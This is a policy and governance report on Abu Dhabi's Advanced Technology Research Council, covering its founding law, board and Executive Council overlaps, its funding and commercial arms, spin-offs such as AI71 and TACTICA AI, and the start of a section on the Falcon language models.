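# Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council as AI model builder and policy voice

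## What the council is and what its founding law allows

The Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC) is a government body in Abu Dhabi, the largest of the seven emirates in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Its three arms fund research, carry it out and turn some of the results into companies. One arm, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), builds the Falcon family of AI models, first released in 2023. ATRC also proposes technology policy to the emirate's government. After its first three years, ATRC had almost 1,000 employees of more than 70 nationalities.

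ATRC belongs to the government of the emirate of Abu Dhabi, not to the UAE's federal government. A President, a Prime Minister and a Cabinet govern the federation, while each emirate keeps its own Ruler and administration. In Abu Dhabi, a cabinet called the Executive Council runs that administration. The same people often hold posts at both levels, and every President of the UAE so far has also been the Ruler of Abu Dhabi. Sheikh Khalifa bin Zayed Al Nahyan held both offices when he signed ATRC's founding law in May 2020. According to the official notice on the website of ASPIRE, ATRC's funding arm, he acted "in his capacity as the Ruler of Abu Dhabi". The law is therefore an emirate law, and the policy that ATRC may propose under it is Abu Dhabi's.

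A separate federal authority for AI and data is responsible for proposing national AI policy and legislation. The UAE's Prime Minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, approved the authority, which reports to the Cabinet, in June 2026, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority*. Within Abu Dhabi, another body, the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council (AIATC), has regulated and implemented AI policy since January 2024, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *UAE President issues a resolution reconstituting Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council*. In practice, federal and emirate roles sometimes overlap. When the UAE joined the International Science Council, a worldwide association of scientific bodies, in July 2026, it chose ATRC, an emirate body, as its national representative on science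 in general, according to Emarat Al Youm's *الإمارات تعلن انضمامها للمرة الأولى إلى مجلس العلوم الدولي «ISC»* (2026).

Falcon began as a family of language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can therefore answer questions, write and summarise. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned. Many leading companies keep these numbers on their own servers and sell access to the model. TII has published Falcon weights, which is known as releasing open weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run, test or change a Falcon model. ATRC calls the models open source, a term that in stricter use would also cover the training data and code. A developer cannot recall weights once others have copied them, so any check meant to prevent a bad release has to happen before publication.

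ATRC is a state body that both builds AI models and helps make policy. Private AI companies also try to influence the rules they work under, but they have to persuade someone in government to take up their ideas. ATRC's founding law lets it send draft legislation directly to the emirate's cabinet. How much this power matters depends on what else the law allows ATRC to do and who has to agree.

### Scope and legal status

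Law No. 14 of 2020 has fifteen articles and fills eight pages of the Government of Abu Dhabi's *The Official Gazette* (2020), in the edition of 31 May. The Ruler signed it on 20 May 2020, and it took effect that day. Its preamble records the Executive Council's approval but no vote by any assembly. The English edition is a translation with at least one clear mistake. Article 1 is worded as if it adds its definitions to an "aforesaid" law of 2013, but the preamble never mentions that law. Arguments based on the law's structure are therefore safer than those that depend on a single English word.

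Article 1 defines ATRC's field of work, "Research and Development in the Field of Advanced Technology". The definition covers all fields and specialties, and artificial intelligence is one of many examples it lists, along with communications, robotics, aerospace, food, medicines, construction and energy. It includes both commercial work and academic research with no commercial aim. It is limited to research and development, so it does not cover the use of AI by a bank, a hospital or a police force.

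That boundary is less clear than it looks. If someone in Abu Dhabi proposed that laboratories must test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, ATRC could reasonably argue that the rule falls within its field because it concerns how models are developed. It would be much harder to argue this for a rule on which decisions a hospital may leave to a finished model. The safety questions that arise before release are closest to ATRC's remit and also bear most directly on its own laboratory.

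Article 2 gives ATRC an "independent corporate personality" and full legal capacity, so it can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. This does not make it independent of the government, because the same article attaches ATRC to the Executive Council and lets the Executive Council move it under any other entity it chooses.

### The powers in Article 4

Article 4 lists eleven powers, and the first two concern policy. Under the first, ATRC proposes the general policy, strategic plans and initiatives for advanced-technology research and submits them to the Executive Council for approval. Under the second, it determines the priorities of the emirate's research sector, which is the part of policy that a university department dependent on public grants would feel most directly. Article 4 requires only that these priorities fit the government's overall direction, so on the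 face of the article ATRC can set them without approval. They may still reach the Executive Council as part of ATRC's strategic plans, which need approval under Article 6.

Several other powers concern funding. ATRC writes the controls and standards for approving, supporting, financing and concluding research contracts, again subject to the Executive Council's approval. It also draws up funding programmes, studies grant applications from academic institutions and individuals, and approves the payments. It launches, approves and supervises research initiatives that the government finances, but this power of supervision does not cover a private company that trains a model in Abu Dhabi with its own money. The 2020 notice on ASPIRE's website describes ATRC as overseeing "all R&D activity in the emirate", which is broader than the law supports.

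ATRC may also do research itself. One paragraph of Article 4 lets it manage and implement research programmes, and another lets it exploit the intellectual property from research "carried out by the Council". These provisions are the legal basis for building Falcon. The law does not mention TII or ATRC's two other arms, and it leaves ATRC's internal structure to a plan that the board adopts and the Executive Council approves.

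The eighth power has the largest commercial consequences. It lets ATRC establish companies or contribute to them, set up laboratories and incubators, and attract and accept investment. The paragraph does not require the Executive Council to approve each new company, although Article 3 requires its approval before ATRC opens a branch office. The Executive Council would presumably see any venture that draws on ATRC's budget when it reviews that budget. Its chairman may also be involved in the decision, because he chairs ATRC's board as well. In October 2024 he approved plans for three ventures under the commercial arm, VentureOne, in data security for the quantum era, autonomous mobility and robotic farming, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed chairs Advanced Technology Research Council board meeting* (2024).

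Such companies can get close to government decision-making. Al Bayan's *حمدان بن محمد* (2026) describes an ATRC meeting in October 2026 at which the UAE's defence minister saw the systems of Tactica AI, a company that uses technology from TII. The systems combine data from many sources into a live picture of events and recommend responses, for use in defence, security, crisis management and running cities. Tactica's co-founder is also TII's chief innovation officer. The article does not establish who owns Tactica, so it does not prove that ATRC used its power to found companies. But it does show that ATRC, which proposes research policy, held a meeting where research staff and a senior government customer came together around a commercial product.

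The remaining powers cover partnerships with financing institutions and agreements with research bodies at home and abroad. ATRC may also delegate some of its powers to another government entity or outsource them to the private sector, if the Executive Council agrees.

A university in Abu Dhabi that wanted public money to train its own language model would have to deal with ATRC, which sets the priorities, drafts the funding standards, judges the application and owns a rival model. It is ordinary for a funder to also do research. The National Institutes of Health in the United States, for example, award grants to universities and run large laboratories of their own. ATRC differs because it also has a broad licence to found companies, which gives it a financial interest. Article 10 counts the returns on ATRC's investments among its sources of income.

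Article 4 does not give ATRC the usual powers of a regulator, such as licensing a model, inspecting someone else's laboratory, fining a company or ordering a product off the market. The council's website nevertheless describes it as responsible for "driving policy and regulation for agile decision-making". It can attach conditions to the money it hands out and draft rules for others to adopt.

### How a proposal becomes a rule

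Articles 6 and 7 give ATRC the power to draft legislation. Under Article 7, the Secretary-General, who runs ATRC day to day, proposes legislation, regulations, policies, decisions and circulars related to ATRC's competencies to the board. Under Article 6, the board approves the legislation and sends it to the Executive Council. The law does not specify the next step, but its own preamble and signature show the usual course for an emirate law, in which the Executive Council approves the text and the Ruler issues it.

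For a rule on testing models before release, the Secretary-General's staff would write the first draft. They would decide what counts as a model, how large it must be before the duty applies, and whether a developer that publishes its weights must do more than one that keeps them private. TII releases open weights, so that last decision would affect its costs. The board, which includes the Secretary-General, would then approve the draft or send it back. The Executive Council would see it only afterwards, with the definitions and exemptions already written. It could rewrite them all, but a cabinet responsible for the whole emirate will often work from the draft it receives.

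The drafting power alone is modest and common. Ministries and agencies in most countries draft legislation in their own fields, usually because they know the subject best, and ATRC probably has more people who understand how to train a language model than any other office in Abu Dhabi's government. ATRC can only propose legislation, and the head of the research authority that preceded it had a power worded in nearly the same way. The difficulty is that this law also makes the office that drafts the rules responsible for a laboratory and a portfolio of ventures.

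### The authority that ATRC replaced

Abu Dhabi created that earlier body, the Abu Dhabi Research and Development Authority, on 30 October 2019. It lasted less than seven months before Article 14 of the new law repealed its statute, Law No. 29 of 2019. Much of ATRC's law closely copies that statute, which appears in *The Official Gazette* (2019) of the Government of Abu Dhabi. The differences between the two laws show what the government wanted to change.

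| | Research and Development Authority (2019) | ATRC (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Department of Education and Knowledge | Executive Council |
| Programmes it may run | Academic research programmes tied to funding | Advanced-technology research programmes in general |
| Intellectual property | From research it funds | From research it carries out or takes part in |
| Founding companies | No such power | Express power |
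| Income from investments | Not listed | Listed |
| Board | Optional, with an advisory role | Compulsory, with power to decide |
| Regular reports | Every six months, to the department | Every three months, to the Executive Council |
| Financial auditors | The department appoints them | ATRC's own board appoints them |
| Emirate's financial rules | Apply, except to research contracts | Apply without that exception |

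The 2019 authority was essentially a funding agency inside the education portfolio. The 2020 law turned it into a body that can do research, own the results and sell them. In its notice, ASPIRE describes ATRC as "assimilating and therefore replacing" the authority, which is fair for the functions ATRC took over but leaves out how much more power it gained.

ATRC is supervised more tightly than its predecessor in some ways and more loosely in others. It reports twice as often and to a higher body, and its research contracts are no longer exempt from the emirate's financial rules. But the old authority's policy proposals had to pass through its parent department, which had no laboratory of its own to protect, before reaching the Executive Council. ATRC's board sends proposals directly to the Executive Council. The board also chooses ATRC's auditors, whereas the parent department chose them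 for the old authority.

### The board and the Executive Council

Law No. 14 checks ATRC mainly by requiring the Executive Council's approval. ATRC needs this approval for its general policy, strategic plans, annual budget, structure and standards for research contracts, and before it accepts a donation. The Executive Council also receives a report on ATRC's work, budget, administration and progress every three months, or whenever it asks. Its chairman appoints ATRC's board and Secretary-General. On paper, ATRC has less freedom than many public research agencies elsewhere.

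The law leaves one gap in its control of ATRC's money. Article 10 lets ATRC accept support from public bodies, private companies, individuals and research funders for specific research, and spend it outside its approved budget. The clause requires that the money go to its stated purpose but, unlike the clause on donations, does not require the Executive Council's consent. The 2019 law had the same arrangement, and research bodies commonly keep outside grants in separate accounts, so this is not a sign of wrongdoing. But ATRC's approved budget does not necessarily show everything it spends.

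How well approval works as a check also depends on who gives it. On the same day as the law, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, then Crown Prince and chairman of the Executive Council, appointed the first board. It had five members, the minimum under Article 5. Sheikh Mohamed's son, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed, chaired it. The other members were Sara Musallam, Mohammed Al Shorafa, Shaikha Al Dhaheri and Faisal Al Bannai, whom Sheikh Mohamed appointed Secretary-General by a separate resolution that day. Sheikh Khaled was already a member of the Executive Council in October 2019, according to a decree in the Government of Abu Dhabi's 2019 gazette, so the two bodies have overlapped since ATRC was founded. In 2020, though, he still had to take the board's proposals to a council that his father chaired.

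Sheikh Mohamed became Ruler of Abu Dhabi and President of the UAE in 2022. In March 2023 he named Sheikh Khaled, the new Crown Prince, as chairman of the Executive Council, along with twelve other members, in a decree published in the March edition of *The Official Gazette* (2023) of the Government of Abu Dhabi. On 7 August Sheikh Khaled, as chairman of the Executive Council, re-formed the board of ATRC under his own chairmanship, by a resolution published in the August edition of *The Official Gazette* (2023). Four of the seven new board members, including Sheikh Khaled, are also listed in the March decree as members of the Executive Council.

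The new board also had many more business leaders. As of April 2024, ATRC's Executive Board listed the heads of the state oil company ADNOC and of two sovereign wealth funds, Mubadala and ADQ, as well as Mansoor Al Mansoori, who was both chair of the emirate's health department and group chief operating officer of G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company. A board like this can get a product financed and into use quickly. But if it had to approve a draft law on AI developers, at least two of its members, Al Mansoori and Al Bannai, would be deciding on rules for organisations they helped to run.

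The Executive Council's approval is still a plausible check on whether ATRC spends sensibly and follows the government's aims, but a weak one on whether those aims are safe. Nine of the thirteen people on the March 2023 list had no seat on ATRC's board, including the head of the finance department, who has good reason to scrutinize a budget. Ministers in any cabinet system submit proposals to a body they sit on, but it is unusual for the cabinet's chairman to have already approved a proposal as chairman of the body that sends it. The other members can object, but they would be opposing a text that their own chairman has endorsed.

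A separate Executive Council resolution, dated 3 August 2023 and published in the same August gazette of the Government of Abu Dhabi, also limits spending. It caps the contracts that the chairman of a government entity may approve alone at 150 million dirhams, about 41 million US dollars. Larger operating contracts go to the Executive Council and its committees, and larger capital projects go to a central office for projects and infrastructure. The resolution applies to "Executive Council entities" as the finance department classifies them, which very probably includes ATRC. It exempts three entities, not including ATRC. A large purchase of chips for training models could exceed the cap and so need approval from outside ATRC, although for operating contracts that approval would come from the Executive Council, which has the same chairman as ATRC.

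### What the law leaves out

Article 12 requires ATRC to have one or more certified external auditors to verify its financial accounts and statements. The law provides for no other outside examiners. The auditors could account for all the money spent on a Falcon model without having reason to ask whether anyone had tested if it could help with cyberattacks or weapons. The law does not require a technical or safety review of what ATRC builds, by its own staff or anyone else. Article 8 does not include risk in the required contents of ATRC's quarterly reports.

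The law also does not require ATRC to publish anything. Its reports go to the Executive Council or the council's delegate. ATRC need not disclose its audited accounts, its standards for awarding research contracts or the list of companies it has founded outside the government. The law provides no board seat for a member from outside government or business, no rule on what members should do when a decision affects another of their employers, and no way for applicants to appeal when ATRC refuses them a grant.

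Other legislation may fill some of these gaps. Article 13 places ATRC under the emirate's general laws on finance and government staff, and such laws often deal with conflicts of interest. Abu Dhabi also has a public audit body, the Abu Dhabi Accountability Authority. A new law reorganised it four months after ATRC's creation, according to the September 2020 edition of *The Official Gazette* (2020) of the Government of Abu Dhabi. Law No. 14 does not mention the authority, but that omission does not exempt ATRC from audit, since a founding law need not repeat what a general law provides.

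The founding law's silence on safety is easy to excuse in May 2020, though it becomes harder to excuse with each model TII releases. Few people outside the field had used a large language model by then, TII had not yet built one, and a founding law for a research body was unlikely to include a clause on testing them. The law was also written for solar panels and medicines as much as for AI.

Fixing this would not take a new law. Article 6 lets the board form permanent committees from its own members "or others", which would allow a safety committee of outside scientists. Article 7 lets the Secretary-General hire experts. The Executive Council can request a report at any time, so it could ask what tests TII ran before a release. It can also add a function to ATRC's list by its own decision. These measures could improve the testing a good deal, but they would not make it independent, because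 any review would answer to ATRC's board or to the Executive Council, and the same man chairs both.

### Changes since 2020

There is fair evidence that nobody had amended Law No. 14 by August 2023. When an Abu Dhabi resolution cites an earlier law that has since changed, it normally adds the words "and its amendments". The resolution that re-formed ATRC's board includes those words when citing the 1974 law on the organisation of government, but not when citing Law No. 14. The gazette can contain drafting errors, as the stray reference in Article 1 shows, but it uses this phrase fairly consistently.

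ATRC's management changed in June 2023, when the Executive Council appointed Shahab Abu Shahab as Director-General by a resolution in the June edition of *The Official Gazette* (2023) of the Government of Abu Dhabi. The 2020 law has no such post and gives the daily running of ATRC to the Secretary-General. The one-sentence resolution does not specify how the two divide the work. The Executive Council had probably approved a new internal structure, as Article 6 allows. In October 2026, Al Bayan still listed Abu Shahab as Director-General and Al Bannai as Secretary-General and an adviser to the UAE President.

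The evidence for the years after 2023 is less direct. Nothing suggests that the Executive Council has used its right under Article 2 to move ATRC elsewhere, and its chairman was still running ATRC's board meetings in October 2024. The 2023 board's three-year term came up for renewal in August 2026. A later amendment to the law remains possible. ATRC's functions could also change without an amendment, because Article 4 lets the Executive Council add to them, delete them or transfer them to another body without asking the Ruler.

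## The three arms: research institute, funding agency and company builder

ATRC's three arms depend on different powers in Article 4 of Law No. 14. TII, the research institute, uses ATRC's powers to run research programmes and exploit the results. ASPIRE, the funding agency, uses ATRC's powers to design funding programmes and pay grants. VentureOne, the company builder, uses ATRC's power to found companies and attract investment.

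ATRC's *Search for a Spanish Partner for a Bilateral R&D Project* (May 2025), a call for industrial partners, describes how the three arms work together. ASPIRE searches the market for possible uses, TII develops technology for those uses, and VentureOne licenses the technology or founds a company to sell it. ATRC calls all three "subsidiaries", which suggests separate organisations under its control, but it does not specify their legal form.

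### TII's laboratories

TII is almost certainly the largest of the three arms, because it runs the laboratories and 1,100 of ATRC's 1,300 employees worked in research and development in May 2025. Only 210 of ATRC's researchers were Emirati early that year, according to Aletihad's *Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed chairs Advanced Technology Research Council board meeting* (2025), so most of the research staff are foreigners. ATRC did not break down its total by arm or research centre, so the figures do not show how many people build Falcon.

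TII's original subjects did not include AI by name. According to The National, ATRC's board chose seven priorities at its first meeting and planned a research centre for each: autonomous robotics, advanced materials, cryptography, digital security, directed energy, quantum computing and secure systems. TII added centres for propulsion, alternative energy and biotechnology in January 2022. ATRC's *Our Structure* now lists ten centres, including one for AI and digital science but none for digital security.

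Cryptographers at TII write encryption software, including a library of methods that should withstand future quantum computers. The directed-energy centre studies uses of high-energy sources. It has opened an electromagnetic compatibility laboratory, which checks that electronic devices do not interfere with one another, and built a prototype radar for finding buried landmines, according to the Technology Innovation Institute's *Advanced Technology Research Council Announces New Commercialization Arm* (2022). The autonomous robotics centre works on drone swarms, underwater vehicles, humanoid robots and driverless racing cars, and on navigation where satellite signals fail.

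Much of TII's work has military as well as civilian uses. ATRC lists security and defence among the sectors TII serves, and its 2025 product list includes Falcon alongside lightweight body armour, secure flight controls for drones and imaging radar. TII, which makes Falcon, aims to serve a broad range of state customers, unlike companies that make only AI.

By May 2025 ATRC counted 1,393 publications and 68 patents since its founding. It also counted 142 technologies at readiness level 4 or above, roughly the stage at which a component works in a laboratory. At the start of 2022 TII had reported just over 200 publications and five patent applications. The 2025 totals are respectable for a young institute, but they cover all its fields and are a weak measure of its AI work.

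There is much less public information about ATRC's budget. Al Bannai, ATRC's Secretary-General, presented a five-year budget proposal in October 2024 and the board approved a budget plan, but the Abu Dhabi Media Office did not publish the amount. ATRC also left its budget out of the Spanish document. Without knowing TII's share of the total and how much pays for Falcon, outsiders cannot compare TII's spending on building models with its spending on testing them.

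### ASPIRE's competitions and grants

ASPIRE's staff consult companies, universities and research institutes, write a problem statement, and then look for people who can solve the problem. One way they do this is through an international competition, the Mohamed Bin Zayed International Robotics Challenge. For the 2023 round, ASPIRE asked universities and inventors for robots that could work with little human help against piracy, smuggling and illegal fishing at sea.

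ASPIRE also organises the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League, in which software drives the vehicles. In 2025 an AI-piloted drone beat a human world champion there, according to ATRC's *Science and Technology into Sovereign Capability*. Such events publicise ATRC, test its robots in public and bring foreign teams to Abu Dhabi.

Grants matter more to the emirate's universities. The main scheme, the ASPIRE Award for Research Excellence, was open in 2021 to any full-time academic at a higher-education institution in the emirate. Projects outside education research could receive up to 1 million dirhams (about 272,000 US dollars) over a maximum of three years, according to ASPIRE (2021). A second award supports young investigators.

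The two schemes together gave 40 million dirhams, about 10.9 million dollars, to 53 projects in 2021, according to ASPIRE's *ATRC Awards AED 40M to 53 R&D Projects Across Key Sectors*. The projects fell into eight sectors, including health, energy and information technology. TRENDS MENA's *ATRC awards $10 million in research funding to 53 R&D projects* reports 370 proposals, so about one in seven succeeded. The average award was roughly 755,000 dirhams.

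Abu Dhabi's education department ran the main scheme before ASPIRE did. In the 2019 round, Khalifa University won 23 of the 48 grants, worth more than 21 million dirhams, according to Khalifa University (2020). The department still took part in the 2021 awards as ASPIRE's partner.

ASPIRE gives larger sums to what it calls virtual research institutes, which bring researchers from several disciplines and from industry into one programme. ASPIRE says it committed more than 200 million dirhams (about 54 million dollars) to three of them over five years, an average of about 13 million dirhams a year for each. United Arab Emirates University hosts two and Khalifa University hosts one, and they study precision medicine, food security and sustainable energy, according to Khalifa University's *Two UAE Universities to Set Up Precision Medicine and Food Security Research* (2022).

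A grant of 1 million dirhams is substantial for a university laboratory. It could pay one or two researchers to study Falcon for three years, but it would not cover training a large rival model.

Al Bannai sits on the governing bodies of both universities that host the institutes. EDGE Group's *His Excellency Faisal Al Bannai* (2025) lists him as a trustee of Khalifa University and a council member of United Arab Emirates University. That biography dates from about three years after the awards and is not evidence that he influenced them. Public research systems in small countries often rely on the same few senior people. Still, a professor at either university who wanted to publish a harsh assessment of Falcon would work for an institution that ATRC's chief executive helps govern and that has received ATRC's money.

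ASPIRE also has a commercial role. ATRC describes it as a "business development arm", and in 2024 it signed 32 agreements for technology trials, packages of projects and other collaboration. ASPIRE therefore both funds academics and finds customers for TII. The two roles can support each other, since people who know what industry needs can write better problem statements. But the commercial role also gives ASPIRE a reason to prefer research that leads to something ATRC can sell.

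### VentureOne and the routes to market

ATRC launched VentureOne in January 2022 to earn money from the intellectual property of TII's centres. One way is to license the technology to other companies. Another is to form a new company around it, which VentureOne supports until the company can sell its own products. VentureOne also looks for venture capital and other outside investment, according to ATRC's *About VentureOne*.

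By May 2025 ATRC had four spin-offs. AI71 sells AI software, QuantumGate protects data against future quantum computers, SteerAI converts ordinary vehicles into self-driving ones, and Nabat restores ecosystems with drones and AI.

Nabat shows how directly research in Abu Dhabi can move from the laboratory to a customer. TII's robotics centre developed machines that map a coastline, plant mangrove seeds at a set depth and spacing, and then monitor the trees. VentureOne built a company around them. In 2025, ATRC planned for Nabat to lead a programme for the emirate's environment agency, covering 26,000 hectares over seven and a half years. Under that plan, the government would have paid for the research, founded the company and become its main early customer.

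TII can also sell technology outright. In May 2026 OPAQUE, a San Francisco company that protects data while AI systems use it, bought cryptographic technology from TII, including methods for training a model on data that stays encrypted or hidden from the other participants. Al Bannai and OPAQUE's co-founder Ion Stoica oversaw the deal, according to CXO Insight Middle East's *OPAQUE acquires Abu Dhabi-developed cryptographic AI technology from TII* (2026). The companies did not announce a price. They also did not mention VentureOne, so ATRC may not send every commercial deal through its commercial arm.

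Ownership is clearest for AI71, which a press release in Zawya (2024) identifies as a subsidiary of VentureOne. ATRC presents the other three as ventures it launched through VentureOne, without listing their shareholders. VentureOne probably controls them, but founders or outside investors may hold part of the equity. Reda Nidhakou, who runs VentureOne, was its acting chief executive in October 2024 and had the full title by June 2026.

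### G42, MGX and MBZUAI

Three other Abu Dhabi organisations work on AI and are easy to confuse with ATRC. G42 is a technology group. One of its companies, Core42, unveiled an Arabic language model, Jais 30B, in 2023, according to AGBI's *Abu Dhabi sets up council to regulate AI* (2024). Jais is a separate family of models from Falcon. Another G42 company, Inception, sells AI products to businesses and government, so it competes with AI71.

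MGX is a technology investment company and has no part in TII's research. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a Deputy Ruler of Abu Dhabi, chairs MGX's board. He also chairs AIATC, the council responsible for the emirate's AI policy, according to Aletihad's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs meeting of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council* (2025).

The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) and TII have signed separate agreements with the World Economic Forum. TII's is for an Abu Dhabi Centre for Frontier Technologies (Dubai Media Office, *Technology Innovation Institute, WEF announce 'Abu Dhabi Centre for Frontier Technologies'*), and MBZUAI's is for a Centre for Intelligent Future (Dubai Media Office).

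Jais's successes and MGX's investments should therefore not be credited to ATRC, and MBZUAI's statements do not commit it. Their leadership does overlap somewhat. Al Bannai sat on Sheikh Tahnoon's AIATC in 2025, and a senior G42 executive sat on ATRC's board in 2024.

### AI71: from Falcon to government software

ATRC launched AI71 in November 2023, six months after the first Falcon models. AGBI (2023) reported that VentureOne would take the company to market, starting with clients in government, medicine, education and law. *Abu Dhabi launches new AI company* (Cabral, 2023) reported that Sheikh Khaled, the Crown Prince and chairman of ATRC's board, formally opened AI71.

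Falcon's weights are open, so anyone can download them and AI71 cannot charge for access alone. It can charge for adapting a model to a customer's work, connecting it to the customer's records and running it on computers the customer controls. A hospital or ministry that does not want to send its data to a foreign company has a reason to pay for that. AI71 has not tied itself to Falcon, and describes its products as using open-source models "such as" the Falcon series.

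AI71 found its first government customer within days. On 30 November 2023 TAMM, Abu Dhabi's platform for government services, announced a pilot with AI71. The Department of Government Enablement (2023), which runs TAMM, said that Falcon models would help answer users' questions and that TAMM would be the first organisation in the UAE to deploy them. By October 2024 the department's head, Ahmed Tamim Al Kuttab, was attending ATRC's board meetings, so an official responsible for choosing the government's software was also helping to direct the parent organisation of one supplier.

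Later events suggest that AI71 has no monopoly on this market. In February 2025 the Department of Government Enablement (2025) said that TAMM ran on several Microsoft products, including the Azure cloud service. TAMM may still have been using Falcon, since a customer can run an open model on Microsoft's computers. But by 2026 the department was also working with G42's Inception on government purchasing (Department of Government Enablement, 2026).

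In November 2026, Abu Dhabi signed a series of agreements on government services and education with OpenAI, a larger competitor to AI71, after Sheikh Khaled met its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026). Sheikh Khaled had opened AI71 three years earlier with government as one of its target markets. His willingness to buy elsewhere is good evidence against the simplest worry about ATRC, that the emirate would have to use whatever its own laboratory makes, but it doesn't show whether ATRC's staff would draft rules that suit AI71.

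AI71 has developed LAW71 for legal work and RAZI71 for healthcare, and both won a UAE government award in November 2024, according to the Technology Innovation Institute (2024). In July 2025 AI71 launched SuperHive, construction software that checks building designs against the local code and prepares them for a permit. AI71 claims the checks are 99 per cent accurate, according to CXO Insight Middle East's *AI71 launches SuperHive* (2025), but it did not publish a test alongside the claim. Municipal authorities are among the intended users, so an error could affect which buildings are approved.

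AI71 sells abroad through Amazon's cloud marketplace (Amazon, 2025). It also earns, or hopes to earn, money from consulting, custom projects and training courses. Its range of services is closer to that of an IT services firm than a frontier AI lab, which is probably sensible for a company whose underlying models are free.

By June 2026 AI71 had also become an investor. It and BlueFive Capital, a Gulf asset manager, led a $60 million funding round for CNTXT AI, a UAE data and AI company, according to Wamda's *CNTXT AI closes $60 million Series A to deploy secure AI infrastructure* (2026). AI71 had made CNTXT its preferred supplier of labelled data in 2024, and it had also bought LocAI, an earlier venture of CNTXT's founder.

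The size of AI71's contribution to the round is not public. The money could have come from sales, VentureOne or another investor, and knowing which would help show whether AI71 can support itself. ATRC reported "sustained growth" at the company in February 2025 but gave no figures for revenue, profit or customers. AI71 is clearly active, but it is not known whether it is commercially successful.

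Al Bannai was AI71's chairman in July 2025. A year later, F4 Fund's *AI71*, a profile for start-up founders, still listed him as chairman, with Mahir Nayfeh as chief executive. Nidhakou of VentureOne is also on the board. Al Bannai, who proposes ATRC's draft legislation, has therefore also chaired a company that sells AI. If he proposed a rule on testing models before release, he would have to weigh its benefits against its costs to a company whose board he led.

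### TACTICA AI: from TII to the defence minister

TACTICA AI makes software that helps people decide what to do in a fast-moving situation. It combines satellite images, maps, public information, video and sensor readings. A user defines the aim of a mission in ordinary language. AI agents, programs that can carry out a series of steps, then choose which data and tools to use and recommend a response. During a flood, for example, an official might ask which districts to evacuate first, and the system would select the relevant images and water readings.

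TACTICA AI introduced its platform publicly in May 2026 at Make it in the Emirates, an industrial event. TII had built the underlying technology in less than 35 days, and it was already in operational use, according to *TACTICA AI Introduces Region's First AI Platform for Mission-Critical, Real-Time Operational Decisions* (2026), a company press release published by City AM. The release describes TACTICA AI as a start-up but lists a TII email address for its press contact. The platform uses models from TII and other suppliers.

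EDGE, Abu Dhabi's state-owned defence group, had already used the name TACTICA for an intelligence platform it launched at an arms fair in the city in February 2025. That platform also combined satellite images, sensor readings and public information, and it used Falcon, according to Global Defense Insight (2025). Inc. Arabia's *Gamechangers* (2025) reports that Chaouki Kasmi, then EDGE's president for technology and innovation, led the launch. He is now TII's chief innovation officer and a co-founder of TACTICA AI.

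Inc. Arabia's *Gamechangers* (2026) profiles a TII researcher and traces TACTICA AI to the institute's Earth-observation laboratories in 2026. TII may have taken over EDGE's product or rebuilt it under the same name. Either way, the 35 days probably cover the latest stage of a longer project, and the claim that TACTICA AI was the region's first publicly known platform of its type is hard to accept.

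The link with EDGE continues. In June 2026 TII showed TACTICA AI at Eurosatory, a defence fair in Paris, alongside two other start-ups that use TII's technology: SIRBAI, which coordinates groups of autonomous machines, including swarms, and CENTAURE.AI, which turns cameras and sensors into a security system. The Technology Innovation Institute's *From Deep Science to Defence Deployment* (2026) describes the three as part of a technology supply that supports EDGE's defence business. Al Bannai, a former chief executive of EDGE, was its chairman in July 2025.

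TII emphasises that people remain in charge of these systems and that AI only interprets, recommends and coordinates. But it also says that CENTAURE.AI can recommend "or" execute a response. TII does not specify whether human oversight means that a person approves each action beforehand or only watches and intervenes when something goes wrong. The second arrangement gives the software much more room to act on a mistake.

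In October 2026 TACTICA AI presented its system to a potential customer, Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed, the UAE's defence minister, at the ATRC meeting described earlier. Omar Al Olama, the federal minister of state for AI, and the director of the defence minister's office also attended, according to Al Bayan. Al Bayan did not report a purchase. When TACTICA AI launched in May, it did not name the organisations already using its software. It has named two partners in satellite-image analysis, Safran of France and Satim of Poland.

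The company has not disclosed its owners either. TII calls it a spin-out, and Middle East AI News' *TII spinout TACTICA AI brings Agentic AI to mission-critical ops* (2026) places it in the same series as AI71 and the other VentureOne companies. But in a profile written after the OPAQUE sale of May 2026, ATRC left it off the list of companies launched through VentureOne. VentureOne, TII, EDGE and Kasmi could each hold shares.

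Who owns TACTICA AI matters because Kasmi's job at TII includes overseeing its research centres and setting their objectives, according to Intelligent CIO Middle East. If he owns part of the company, he could gain personally when a centre works on something it needs. If a state body owns all of it, he may have no more at stake than any other public employee with two posts. Universities face the same problem when professors found companies, and usually require them to declare any shares and stay out of decisions that affect the company. TII and TACTICA AI did not mention such an arrangement at the launch.

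## The Falcon models and how near they come to the frontier

AI71 and TACTICA AI both sell software that can run on TII's models. As the models become more capable, the software becomes more useful, and TII needs to check more before it publishes the models' weights.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones of its time. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023), which describes TII's early models, uses a slightly stricter definition, under which a frontier model must exceed the most advanced existing ones. It names OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 as early examples and notes that the goal keeps moving. A model can therefore fall behind the frontier just because others improve.

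Frontier-style development means training general-purpose models from scratch. The developer starts with random weights and has to supply the data, the software and often thousands of chips. Many organisations instead adapt weights that others have published. A laboratory that can train from scratch could build a much more capable model if it spent more on computing, so its skills, as well as its current products, matter for oversight.

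TII has done frontier-style model development since 2022. By TII's own tests, Falcon-180B came close to the frontier in 2023, but no later Falcon model has. TII now aims mainly for models that perform well for their size.

### The 2023 models and filtered web data

TII began writing its training software in August 2022 and started training in December. It produced three models, with 7, 40 and 180 billion parameters. It trained the largest, Falcon-180B, on 3.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), using up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips in Amazon's cloud. Almazrouei and colleagues called this the largest openly documented training run.

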